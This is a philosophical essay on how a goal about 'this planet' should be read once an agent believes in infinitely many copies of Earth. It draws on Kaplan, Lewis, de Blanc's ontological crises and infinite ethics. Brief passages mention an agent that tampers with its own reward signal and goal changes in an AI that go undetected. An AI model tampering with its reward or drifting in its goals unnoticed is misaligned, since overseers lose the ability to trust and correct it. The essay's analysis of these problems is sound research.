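On Kaplan's view, a speaker can refer to one planet out of infinitely many even if no inspection could tell him which one it is. In his example, kidnappers have locked an heiress in the trunk of a car, and she knows neither the time nor where she is. She thinks, "It is quiet here now." Her "here" refers to the place she is in, and her thought is true if that place is quiet. Similarly, anyone who stands at the exact centre of the Sahara, and nobody else, can call it "here", even if it has no distinguishing features.

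The heiress doesn't know where she is, though, and knowing would help her escape. Lewis discusses Lingens, an amnesiac whom Perry had imagined lost in a library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he can't learn from any book that he is the man in the biography or that this is the library described. A map of the countryside has the same limitation if no dot marks where the map is. It can be perfectly accurate and still not show the traveller where he is.

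In a later version, Lingens knows he is either in the library at Stanford, where the way out is downstairs, or on a low floor at Widener, where the way out is up. He has read that there is a lost amnesiac in each. If both men go down, one gets out and the other does not, in the same world. Lingens wants to be the man who gets out, so he can't choose whether to go up or down by asking which world he would like to be actual. He needs to know which man he is, or at least how likely each possibility is.

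The agent with the planet is usually better off. It shares its evidence with infinitely many copies, and if the best action is the same for all of them, it does not need to know which one it is. Knobe and colleagues hold that in an infinite universe the frequency of an outcome equals its probability. On that view, the agent's estimates imply that about 85 per cent of planets exactly like this one until now stay habitable if they get the seed store, and 90 per cent if they get the asteroid defence. The agent could be on any of them, so its own chances are the same as when it believed in only one Earth. It can use the copies as a sample to estimate its own chances without having to care what happens to them.

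An agent would sometimes benefit from knowing more about which planet it is on. If half of these planets will need the defence and the other half the store, an agent that learned which half it was in could choose better. But not knowing which half it is in is ordinary uncertainty about the future. An agent on an Earth with no copies would face the same odds if it did not know whether to expect an asteroid or a crop disease.

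Pointing can also pick out the right thing without guiding action. In another of Kaplan's examples, which Lewis retells, a man sees someone in a reflecting glass whose trousers are on fire. He believes that this person is in danger. The person is himself, but he does not yet believe "my trousers are on fire", so he stands there watching. An agent in a small closed universe could make a similar mistake. It might see an asteroid approaching a planet, by light that had travelled all the way round the universe, and pity the inhabitants of "that planet" without realising that the planet was its own.

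### A goal on paper

People die, move and hand on their work, so a goal about one planet has to keep referring to that planet when it is written down. Suppose the agent writes "Keep this planet habitable" and sends the note to a colony on another planet. A colonist who takes the words at face value will look after the colony's planet instead, because the sentence has the same character there but a different content.

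Kaplan found this problem in the work of Gottlob Frege, whose example is a Dr Lauben who wants to tell other people that he has been wounded. Lauben is aware of himself in a way that nobody else can be, and he cannot convey that awareness by saying "I". Frege suggested that he uses "I" in the sense of "he who is speaking to you at this moment", which his listeners can grasp. But another person might have been speaking, so Kaplan held that the description should only identify Lauben, and that the thought is then about the man himself. Kaplan invented the word "dthat", pronounced like "that", to turn a description into a direct reference to whatever it picks out in the situation.

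The agent could use the same device and write "the planet from which this sheet came". A colonist can trace the sheet back to Earth. If infinitely many copies of the agent write the same words, each sheet still leads back to the planet it came from. The name "Earth" also works, as long as the colonist's use of it descends from ours. A description like the one in the foundation's charter would also lead the colonist to the right planet, but only by luck. It fits every exact copy of Earth equally well, and the colonist finds ours because even the nearest copy is too far away for a letter to reach.

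An agent can end up pursuing its goal on the wrong planet without noticing. Kaplan asks what someone has to believe today in order to have kept yesterday's belief that "it is a nice day today". Usually we replace "today" with "yesterday". Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, would do the same and so refer to the wrong day, but Kaplan thinks it strange to conclude that he could not keep the belief at all. He leaves the problem open. An agent that leaves Earth must similarly replace "this planet" with "that planet" or "the planet I came from". If it travels asleep and wakes up on another world without knowing that it has moved, it will still say "keep this planet habitable" but start working on the new planet instead of Earth. It would say that its goal had not changed, and it would be right if the goal had always been to look after whatever planet it was on.

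### An agent with nothing but a description

Most people who care about Earth can use all of these methods. Their description may fail to single out one planet, but their memories and their position still do. The foundation may have only its charter. Its staff could say "here", but if the founders meant the written description to be the whole goal, the staff's position doesn't settle which planet the goal refers to any more than their copies' positions do.

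Adding detail to the charter won't help, because of the proof about finite descriptions. Learning more about the universe won't help either, as another of Lewis's examples shows. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Philosophers whom Lewis calls Haecceitists might object that there could be a second world exactly like this one except that the gods have changed places, so a god who doesn't know which god he is doesn't know which world he is in. Lewis replies that telling the god which world is actual would not help, because that world would still have two mountains and, for all he knew, he could be on either.

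Lewis applies the same example to desire. Suppose the gods want their world to be exactly as it is, but neither cares which god he is. They have a preference about every fact, yet neither prefers to be the god on the tallest mountain, though he could. The foundation with the written description is in a similar position. It could know the fate of every planet in the universe and have a firm view about how many should flourish, and still have no reason to favour the planet it is on.

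Its trustees could add the words "the planet that our offices are on" and say that they were only clarifying the founders' intention. That would be true if the founders were thinking of their own home when they wrote the charter. If the founders wanted there to be planets of this kind, the trustees would be replacing one goal with another. The founders themselves might be unable to say which they meant, because they wrote the charter believing that there was only one Earth.

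## How a new world model can change what a goal covers

Once the foundation's trustees believe in the copies, they have to carry the charter's goal over from their old world model to the new one, and how they do this affects what the goal covers. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean a world model. An agent's utility function covers only the states in its world model, so if the agent adopts a better model, the function may not apply to any state the agent now believes in.

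In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined, and its new model may not mention them. De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of what the agent perceives, since the possible perceptions stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an artificial agent, works this way, always trying to maximise a reward signal. But de Blanc points out that the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with that signal.

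### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc instead translates the goal. In his models, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent's sensors give a reading. A table T holds the probability of each new state given the action and the previous state, and a table A holds the probability of each reading given the new state. The agent has an old model, O₀, and a new one, O₁, with the same possible actions and readings. Its utility function U is defined only for the states of O₀.

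De Blanc builds a map φ from the new states to the old ones. A new state can correspond to a mix of old states, for example 70 per cent to one and 30 per cent to another. Its utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those percentages. He writes this as U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then the old utility function U.

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should pair up their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He also introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. To test the maps, he translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's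 prediction. He applies the same test in the other direction, and compares the sensor readings too.

He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when they are equal. The best pair of maps minimises

Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sums run over the possible actions. (The printed formula has an extra map in both sensor terms, but this must be a misprint, because the tables would not then have matching sizes.)

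De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a computer search ten times from random starting values and found several solutions that small changes could not improve. In the best one, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the old ends, and the second and fourth positions correspond to the old second and third. The middle position has no natural counterpart, so it is divided almost evenly between the old second position (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as one would hope.

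The split did no harm because both old positions had a utility of 0. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, the middle one would have received a utility of about 0.5, although nobody had decided that it was half as good. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

### One Earth becomes two

Suppose the old model contains one planet, which is either habitable (H) or barren (B), and the agent's rule gives 1 to H and 0 to B. The new model contains two planets that have matched in every detail until now, with an agent on each. Its four states are HH, HB, BH and BB, with one letter for each planet. In both models, a habitable planet has an 80 per cent chance of staying habitable over the next period, and a barren one stays barren. In the new model, the two planets' chances are independent.

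One map keeps only the first letter, so HB becomes H and BH becomes B. Another keeps only the second. Both reproduce the old model's predictions exactly, because each planet behaves as the single planet did. Swapping the two planets' names turns the first map into the second and leaves the new model unchanged. De Blanc requires that names make no difference, so both maps must get the same score. The method therefore gives no reason to apply the goal to one planet rather than the other. The agents' past observations don't help, since both agents have seen the same things.

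This tie arises because the new model describes the universe from outside. If we mark the agent's position, as in Lewis's centred worlds, its sensors belong to one planet. Only the map that reads that planet's letter will predict the readings once the planets diverge, so de Blanc's test would choose it. But the map depends only on the two models, and the utility function is applied afterwards, so the test would choose the same map for any agent on that planet. A father who is attached to this Earth and a foundation that wants planets of this kind to flourish could have the same two models and give the same numbers to H and B. The method would then give them the same new goal. It identifies the planet that the agent's observations come from, but doesn't determine whether the agent cares about any others.

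Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a more general translation problem, in which Alice and Bob have models that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is. The observations must be independent once the value of either variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then be sure only if each observation is also enough, by itself, to work out the value of her variable. Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be worked out from any sizeable part of the gas. Once the temperature is known, the details of separate parts are unrelated.

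Harvest records and river records might each show whether this planet is habitable but be otherwise unrelated. If so, any model that predicts the same records and accounts for the connection between them must also specify whether this planet is habitable, even if the model contains a million copies of the planet. An agent can therefore recover its old concept of "the planet" in the new model. The theorem does not help decide whether a goal that used that concept should now extend to other planets.

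### Four readings of one goal

Number the planets from 1 to n, with this planet as number 1. Let hᵢ be 1 if planet i stays habitable, and 0 otherwise. The goal of keeping this planet habitable could then mean any of the following:

- *Here*: the score is h₁, so only this planet counts.
- *Total*: the score is h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, the number of copies that do well.
- *Some-copy*: the score is 1 if at least one copy does well, and 0 otherwise.
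- *Share*: the score is the total divided by n.

If n is 1, all four scores equal h₁. When the agent believed in one Earth, the seed store scored 0.85 and the asteroid defence 0.90 on every reading, so none of its choices could have shown which reading it was following. Many other rules would have given the same scores, such as one that requires every copy to do well or one that counts the other copies at half weight.

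The readings can disagree if a choice affects more than one planet. Real copies are too far away for that, so suppose, unrealistically, that the second planet is within reach. A ship carrying protective equipment lands only on this planet today, so the two planets stop being exact copies. Under option X, the agent keeps most of the equipment here, and the chance of staying habitable is 0.9 here and 0.6 there. Under option Y, it divides the equipment equally, and the chance is 0.78 on each planet, independently.

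X does better on the here reading, by 0.9 to 0.78. Y does better on the total reading, with 1.56 expected habitable planets to X's 1.5, and on the share reading, by 0.78 to 0.75. On the some-copy reading, X fails only if both planets become barren, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. For Y the chance is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.048, so X does slightly better, by 0.96 to 0.952. Only the some-copy comparison assumes that the two planets' fates are independent. If a single disaster would ruin both planets under Y, Y would score 0.78 on that reading, and the other scores would not change.

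The total and the share always rank the options the same way when every option leaves the same number of planets. If a third copy existed under both X and Y, with a 0.5 chance of staying habitable, the totals would be 2.0 for X and 2.06 for Y, and Y would still be better on both readings. But suppose option Z divides the equipment as Y does and also creates a third planet, exactly like Earth as it was this morning, with a 0.5 chance of staying habitable.

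| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here | **0.9** | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.56 | **2.06** |
| Some-copy | 0.96 | 0.952 | **0.976** |
| Share | 0.75 | **0.78** | 0.687 |

The third planet raises the total but lowers the share, because it is less likely to do well than the other two. Z also beats X on the some-copy reading, because the third planet adds another chance of success.

An earlier example of this disagreement appears in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), which discusses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a coin and wake her once on heads or twice on tails, and at the second waking she does not remember the first. Each time she wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She treats her two wakings as separate agents and cares about both. If she adds up their winnings, she loses £x on heads and gains £2(1 − x) on tails, so she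 should buy at any price below about 67p. If she averages them, she gains only £(1 − x) on tails and should pay no more than 50p. Total and share can therefore disagree even when chance, rather than her choice, determines the number of copies.

De Blanc's method cannot accommodate all four readings equally well. A map that sends HB half to H and half to B produces the share reading. The some-copy reading needs a map that sends both HB and BH to H, but this map makes worse predictions, because the chance that at least one of two planets survives the next period is 0.96, while the old model gives 0.8. No map produces the total reading, because a weighted average of 0 and 1 cannot be 2. A programmer who adopted the method for technical reasons would therefore rule out one reading and penalise another before considering the agent's goals.

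### Keeping the old model

People don't normally translate their goals like this. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects like coins and furniture. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function no longer gets the kind of input it was designed for.

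Dai thinks that human world models resemble the robot's original one. They contain oneself, other people and "dumb matter" as basic things, and a person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "SELF" differently from the others. When people learn physics, they keep this model and their goals and consult the physics only for particular purposes, so they don't have to work out which patterns of particles are pain or which are themselves. Dai considers this rather clever, but he doubts that it would work in a future where people might have "a zillion copies of themselves".

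The workaround handles the copies that cosmologists describe. The father comforting his daughter can keep a model with one daughter in it, because nothing he does for her depends on the others. The workaround would fail if the copies came within reach, as in the example of the ship. The label "SELF" marks one object, so someone about to divide resources with an exact copy would have to decide whether the copy should have the label too.

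Keeping the old model can also lead to strange behaviour. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an artificial agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible and can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Experiments then reveal nuclear physics. The agent would conclude that a giant computer made of classical atoms was simulating the experiments, and would try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It would behave exactly like an agent that accepted nuclear physics but gave the same utility to every possible outcome in a nuclear universe.

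The foundation could end up in a similar position. Suppose the trustees follow Lewis's strict standard and decide that the charter refers to no planet if more than one fits its description. Every universe with copies then scores 0 whatever they do, so only the possibility that Earth is unique can affect their choices. They will do whatever would be best for a single Earth, however unlikely they think it is that Earth is unique. They would choose the asteroid defence over the seed store, as they would under the here reading.

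### What could settle the reading

Requiring goals to be consistent does not decide between the readings, because each is consistent. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of someone who values warmth and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This person could consistently stop caring about warmth altogether or start caring about the motion. The article recommends the second as a default, so that whatever a valued thing turns out to be made of inherits its value. According to the article, this is harder when one valued thing turns out to be two, for example if someone had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as a single kind of warmth. Copies of Earth present a similar difficulty.

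How a goal was formed is one source of evidence about what it covers. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent cares about its own perceptions. The second has a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of itself. The third starts by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. If there are no copies, all three seem to care only about themselves. But an exact copy of the second agent fits the description in its goal, so the second agent cares about its copies permanently. An exact copy of the third has made the same observations, so the third cares about its copies until their experiences diverge. These differences could be predicted from the agents' designs, but not from their past behavior alone.

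A second possibility is to ask what the agent would have chosen if it had considered the case in advance. The answer may depend on when we ask. Suppose that before the ship arrived, each planet had an even chance of receiving it. An agent that cared only about its own planet would then have wanted whoever got the equipment to choose Y, which gives its planet a chance of 0.78. X would give it 0.9 or 0.6 with equal probability, or 0.75 on average. After the ship lands here, the same agent with the same goal prefers X. A comment on Dai's post describes a similar conflict. An egoist who is about to be copied would want the copy that gets to choose to give two units of pleasure to the other copy instead of keeping one, but that copy would keep the one. (One proposed rule avoids this by averaging a goal over all the symmetric positions the agent might occupy, which here gives the same result as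 the share reading.)

When someone else wrote a goal, we can ask what they would have wanted. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) considers an artificial agent whose programmer, now dead, thought in terms of Newtonian physics and wanted it to count only people who exist now. According to relativity, there is no single "now" that includes distant galaxies. Using the agent's own clock would match the programmer's words most closely, but then two instances of the agent moving at different speeds could disagree by centuries about when distant people begin to matter. The agent could instead look for a rule that served the programmer's underlying purpose, which might mean abandoning his words. *Ontological Crises* describes all of the options as somewhat counterintuitive. The trustees of the foundation face the same choice between the charter's description and the reasons for writing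 it.

Exact copies of the founders would all give the same answer, so having copies would not make the founders harder to consult.

The third approach is to ask what the agent endorses on reflection. Arbital suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. A child who grew up knowing that there were other Earths would very probably still love her own family and home, just as a child whose cousins are identical twins loves the particular cousin she plays with. For personal attachments, reflection and the history of the goal both support the here reading. They give less guidance about the charter. A founder who had always known about the copies might have written "our planet", but might equally have seen no reason to favour it. Reflection can also leave people unsure what to do with their own reactions. Dai doesn't know whether we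 should keep our selfish values or go back to the impartial ones that his third agent starts with. If neither the history of a goal nor the agent's considered judgement determines a reading, adopting one is a new decision, and the agent should make it openly.

### Why the change can pass unnoticed

Dai's robot crashed, so its owner would have known that something was wrong. Discovering copies of Earth need not cause such a failure. Dai doubts that losing faith in God is much of an ontological crisis, because a model with oneself, other people and matter but no gods is so similar to the previous one. By that standard, the change from one Earth to many is also mild, because the new model still contains planets, oceans and people, and every word in the goal still applies to something.

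Suppose an agent's goal is represented by a program that lists the planets fitting a description and calculates a score from the list. The program might take the first planet, add up the habitable ones, check whether there are any, or calculate the average. While the list has one entry, all four versions give the same result, and the programmer may have chosen between them for speed or out of habit. When the list grows, the versions follow different readings of the goal, except the first, which favours whichever planet happens to come first. Arbital makes the general point with an agent whose goal is to make diamonds. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. A new definition of "carbon" may settle this without anyone having considered it.

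Even after the list grows, the agent's behaviour may not reveal which reading of the goal it uses. If an act affects only this planet and the number of copies is finite, raising this planet's chance also raises the total and the share. It raises the chance that at least one copy does well too, unless another copy is already certain to. The agent will therefore keep choosing the asteroid defence over the seed store on all four readings. This agreement can fail with infinitely many copies, because the total may be infinite whatever the agent does. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, says that changes of this sort in an artificial agent could go undetected until something goes wrong. In the two-planet example, the agent's choices would not reveal its reading until the ship landed.

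## What the goal asks for if it covers every copy

A ship that could reach a second Earth is imaginary. The agent's real choices affect only this planet, like the choice between the seed store and the asteroid defence. If there are infinitely many copies, both purchases score the same on the total, some-copy and share readings.

### Scores that one planet cannot change

If 85 per cent of infinitely many copies stay habitable, the total is infinite, and one more habitable planet does not make it larger. Suppose the habitable planets are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If one more planet joins them, it can take number 1 while every other planet moves up by one, and the list uses the same numbers as before. The same method works for a billion extra planets. Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that this threatens several popular moral theories with paralysis. These theories add up the good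 in the world, and if the world already contains an infinite amount, they seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does.

Counting each barren planet as −1 does not help, because the agent then has to add infinity to minus infinity, which is undefined. Schwitzgebel compares a large gift to charity with burning down a neighbour's house. If good outweighs bad on the largest scales, both acts lead to a total of plus infinity. If bad outweighs good, both lead to minus infinity. If they balance on average, the running total drifts up and down forever. He recommends that we stop judging acts by their total consequences over the life of the universe.

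The some-copy reading, on which the goal is met if at least one copy of Earth stays habitable, is easier to satisfy. If there are infinitely many independent copies, each with the same nonzero chance of staying habitable, at least one does so with probability 1. The score is therefore 1 before the agent has done anything, and the agent could correctly report that its goal was met even if our own Earth became uninhabitable.

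For the share reading, the agent needs a meaning for "the proportion that do well", because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. Knobe and colleagues define it as the limit that the proportion inside a sphere of space approaches as the sphere grows. This limit does not depend on where the sphere is centred. Saving one planet raises the proportion by one part in a million in a sphere that contains a million copies, and by one part in a trillion in a sphere that contains a trillion, so it does not change the limit.

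The definition also depends on taking the planets in the order they lie in space. If half of them stay habitable, someone could list two habitable planets, then a barren one, and keep repeating that pattern. The list would eventually include every planet exactly once, but the proportion of habitable planets along it would approach two thirds.

Only the here reading still separates the two purchases, with 0.85 for the store and 0.90 for the defence.

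### When the agent is unsure how large the universe is

The evidence for infinitely many copies is far from conclusive, so a reasonable agent will give some probability to Earth being unique. Suppose it gives 10 per cent to that and 90 per cent to infinitely many copies. On the some-copy reading, the store scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985 and the defence scores 0.99, so the defence is better by 0.005. The same calculation gives it the same advantage on the share reading. On the here reading its advantage is 0.05, ten times as much.

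The agent still buys the defence on all three readings, but on the some-copy and share readings the whole advantage comes from the possibility that there are no copies. If better evidence about distant space convinced the agent that the chance of a unique Earth was only one in a million, that advantage would shrink to 5 in 100 million. The agent would then give up defending its own planet for almost any other use of the money.

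The total reading has a different problem. Schwitzgebel points out that even a 0.01 per cent chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite, or undefined, for every option. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a rule called *stochastic dominance*, which does not use expected totals. Under this rule, one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Both purchases give a 90 per cent chance of an infinite total. The defence gives a 99 per cent chance of a total of at least 1, and the store gives 98.5 per cent, so the rule still favours the defence, although the choice again depends entirely on the chance that the universe is small.

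An agent that cares about averages can give far too much weight to small universes. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* considers Ava, who wants the average welfare of everyone who ever lives to be as high as possible. She believes there are 10^18 beings with welfare, but gives a one-in-a-billion chance to *solipsism*, the idea that she is the only one. She can give a thousand others a thousand units of welfare each, or take one unit for herself. If the others are real, the gift raises the average by a million divided by 10^18, or 10^-12. If she is alone, taking the unit raises the average by 1, so the one-in-a-billion chance of solipsism gives this choice an expected gain of 10^-9. Ava should therefore take the unit, although she is almost certain that the gift would do a million times more good.

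On the share reading, the agent with the planet resembles Ava. It should act almost as if Earth were unique, no matter how strong the evidence for copies is. This does no harm when the agent can reach only one planet, because what is best for a unique Earth is also best for the one it can reach.

### Goldfinches, paintings and the end of a civilisation

The donor who wants more goldfinches cannot increase the total if it is already infinite, so Knobe and colleagues suggest she ask whether she really cares about the total. She may be content to add some goldfinches without removing any elsewhere, or to increase the number around here. I doubt many donors would cancel their gifts on hearing about eternal inflation, so most of them probably had one of these weaker aims all along.

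Knobe and colleagues also consider people who care about uniqueness. An art collector may value a painting because there has never been anything quite like it in the whole world. A scientist may be proud of being the only person ever to have had a certain insight, and an environmentalist may care about a herd because its animals are the last of their species. If space is infinite in the way the argument requires, all three are mistaken when they take uniqueness literally. Knobe and colleagues ask whether it would be enough for the painting to be the only one of its kind within 10^100 parsecs (a parsec is about 3.26 light years). It very probably is, because that distance in metres has fewer than 120 digits, while Tegmark's estimate of the distance to the nearest copy of a person has about 10^29 digits.

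The same question arises about a nuclear war or an asteroid that destroyed our civilisation, since infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours until then would survive. Knobe and colleagues say the answer depends on why we feared the loss. The copies are no comfort to someone attached to Earth's own people and institutions. Someone who feared instead that the universe would no longer contain anything like the human race was relying on a false assumption. Knobe and colleagues think our actual concern mixes many beliefs and emotions, and they leave open how much of it should change.

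Copies of Earth should make the loss of our civilisation less worrying only to the extent that we have good reason to believe they exist. If there is a 10 per cent chance that we are unique, even someone who cares only about uniqueness should keep a tenth of the concern they would feel at losing the only human civilisation in existence. That is still a great deal of concern.

### Knutzen's argument

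In *Every History* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 24 September 2024), Knutzen applies the argument to everything we do. He combines two hypotheses. The *every history hypothesis* is that the universe contains all physically possible finite histories. The *powerlessness hypothesis* is that nothing we do affects which finite histories are actual. He concludes that, if both are true, nothing we do affects the moral quality of the world as a whole.

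The argument needs only histories that closely match ours up to somebody's choice and then diverge, not exact copies. Knutzen argues that we have no reason to believe in a mechanism that stops particles from producing histories that differ only slightly. Such a mechanism would be needed if histories were so widely spaced that the nearest alternative to ours was one in which animals never diversified in the Cambrian period. He restricts the claim to "live" options, because an agent's character may rule some choices out. His example is Gavrilo Princip, who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 and whose duplicates elsewhere did not shoot.

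To support the powerlessness hypothesis, he uses the example of Ayumi, whom you can help with little sacrifice. Even if you help her, some of your duplicates will fail to help their own Ayumis. Suppose your duplicates help two thirds of the time. The laws of physics explain that ratio, and your choice does not change it. You make a *local* difference, to Ayumi, but no *global* difference to the overall pattern. The same would be true if only 95 per cent of the possible histories occurred, since you could not change which ones were missing.

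He concludes that our lives are globally insignificant, but that they matter around here as much as we always thought, and that worthwhile projects and relationships still give them meaning. He also concludes that we should promote value around here, because nobody in an infinite universe could follow the unrestricted instruction to promote value, even approximately.

His third consequence is a challenge to *impersonal consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one that makes the world best from what Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", from which no location is special. In some histories humanity dies out in the late Pleistocene, in others early in the 22nd century or late in the 567th, and all of these happen somewhere. Knutzen asks why an impersonal observer should care which of them we are in. He finds it easier to make sense of our concern if some reasons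 do not come from promoting value. For instance, we owe people respect, and slavery here is no less wrong because it also exists elsewhere. He cites Johann Frick, who holds that preserving humanity is a fitting response to its value, and Samuel Scheffler, who compares our concern for humanity's future to our concern for our own children and friends.

Knutzen does not claim to have refuted impersonal consequentialism, but he rejects the conclusion that nothing matters. He thinks it is much more likely that an argument for that conclusion contains a mistake than that our reasons to help people are illusory.

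His challenge depends on treating the whole world as a pattern of kinds of history. If you refuse to help Ayumi, the pattern stays the same, but she goes without help, and no duplicate elsewhere makes up for it by helping someone it would have refused. Your choice changes what happens in your region and leaves every other region as it would have been, so it is not merely self-locating, as he says, like choosing a seat in a theatre. The universe in which you help therefore differs from the one in which you refuse only in your region, where it is better. An impersonal observer who cares about Ayumi as much as about anyone else has a reason to prefer it, and that reason does not refer to your location.

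Whether this makes the whole better depends on how strictly impartial we are about where planets are. An infinite row of planets that are alternately habitable and barren can be written 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... If the agent saves the second planet, the row becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... Both rows contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the planets can turn either row into the other. If rearranging planets never changes a row's value, then saving the second planet didn't make the row better.

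*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which extends ordinary arithmetic to infinite quantities, accepts the second alternative. It holds that swapping finitely many items in an infinite series leaves the series' value unchanged, but rearranging infinitely many can change it. This seems to me the better choice. Our belief that rearrangement does not matter comes from thinking about a few people exchanging fates, and it still holds in those cases. We are at least as sure that saving a planet is good when nobody else loses by it.

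### Better for someone and worse for nobody

Knobe and colleagues recommend something like this to utilitarians, who would give up the aim of increasing total happiness and keep a weaker principle, that an act is right if it makes some finite group of people happier and affects nobody else. Economists call the general idea a *Pareto* principle. By this principle, a universe in which the agent saves this planet is better than one in which it does not.

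The principle has to be applied to a list of things that can do better or worse, such as persons or times. According to *Infinite utility* (2021), Cain showed in 1995 that these two choices can conflict. Imagine infinitely many people who live forever, each having either a good day or a bad one. In universe A, everyone starts with bad days, and each day one more person switches permanently to good ones. In universe B, everyone starts with good days, and each day one more person switches permanently to bad ones. Applied to persons, the principle ranks A higher, because each person there has a finite number of bad days followed by endless good ones. Applied to times, it ranks B higher, because on every day infinitely many people in B have a good day and only finitely many have a bad one, while the opposite is true in A.

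In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) faces a similar conflict between persons and regions of space and time, and he chooses regions. He argues that if we compare person by person, many realistic outcomes cannot be compared. The agent's choice between a seed store and an asteroid defence shows why this could happen. The two projects would send people to different jobs in different towns, where they would have different children. After a thousand years, there might be hardly anyone alive who would have existed under both choices, so the person-by-person rule would have little to compare, though the planet would exist either way. *Infinite utility* argues that a different choice of list avoids these difficulties and lets us rank a broad class of such outcomes.

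### Comparing totals over growing regions

A Pareto principle does not apply when an act helps some and harms others. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a stronger method in 1997, and later philosophers have developed it. The method compares two options by adding up the value under each inside a sphere that grows from a chosen centre. As *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* explains it, an option is better if its total overtakes the other's and then stays ahead forever.

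This way, the agent only has to find the difference between two finite totals, not compare two infinite ones. If one option saves this planet and changes nothing else, the difference is 0 until the sphere reaches Earth and 1 at every larger size. If the option saved this planet and ruined two others, the difference would eventually be −1. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson say that many methods of this kind agree in practice that when we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can reason as if only that part existed.

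For uncertain outcomes, the agent can compare the chances at each place separately. Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation and risk* (2020) attributes this method to Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham, who proposed it independently. The defence gives this planet a 0.90 chance instead of 0.85, and every planet out of reach has the same chance as before. (This leaves aside whether the agent's choice is evidence about what its copies choose.)

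#### A series of plus and minus ones

These methods become less reliable when an act affects infinitely many places. Suppose an act makes infinitely many planets better by one unit and infinitely many worse by one unit. If we alternate gains and losses, as +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. If we list two gains for every loss, as +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 and grows without limit. If we list two losses for every gain, it falls without limit. Each list still includes every change exactly once, because neither the gains nor the losses run out.

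Lee's *A Puzzle about Sums* discusses a related theorem that the sum of an infinite series can depend on the order of its terms. If the terms were the weights of objects, their total weight would seem to depend on the order in which someone weighed them, which Lee finds very hard to believe. It is about as hard to believe that a universe could become better because someone counted its planets in a different order.

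Counting outwards through space rules out most, but not all, of these orders. Suppose a row of planets stretches endlessly in both directions from a gap, and an act makes every planet to the right of the gap better by one unit and every planet to the left worse by one. If we count outwards from the gap, gains and losses always balance. If we start from the fifth planet on the right, gains are eventually ten ahead and stay there. If we start from the fifth planet on the left, losses are ten ahead. Agents on those two planets, each counting from their own, would disagree about whether the act had improved the universe.

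*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* acknowledges that some consequentialists will dislike giving location any moral importance, but argues that position in space and time is the only order natural and essential enough to use. Under relativity, however, observers in relative motion disagree about distances and about which events are simultaneous, so their growing spheres take in events in different orders. *Evaluating the Infinite* acknowledges that its own method would need substantial further development to work in a physically realistic universe. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* treats a related difficulty as comparable in severity to the original problem of infinite totals.

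None of this changes the choice between the store and the defence, as long as the purchase affects finitely many places. If the only change is a gain of 1 on this planet, every order of counting eventually reaches that gain, and the total stays at 1 from then on.

#### Effects without end

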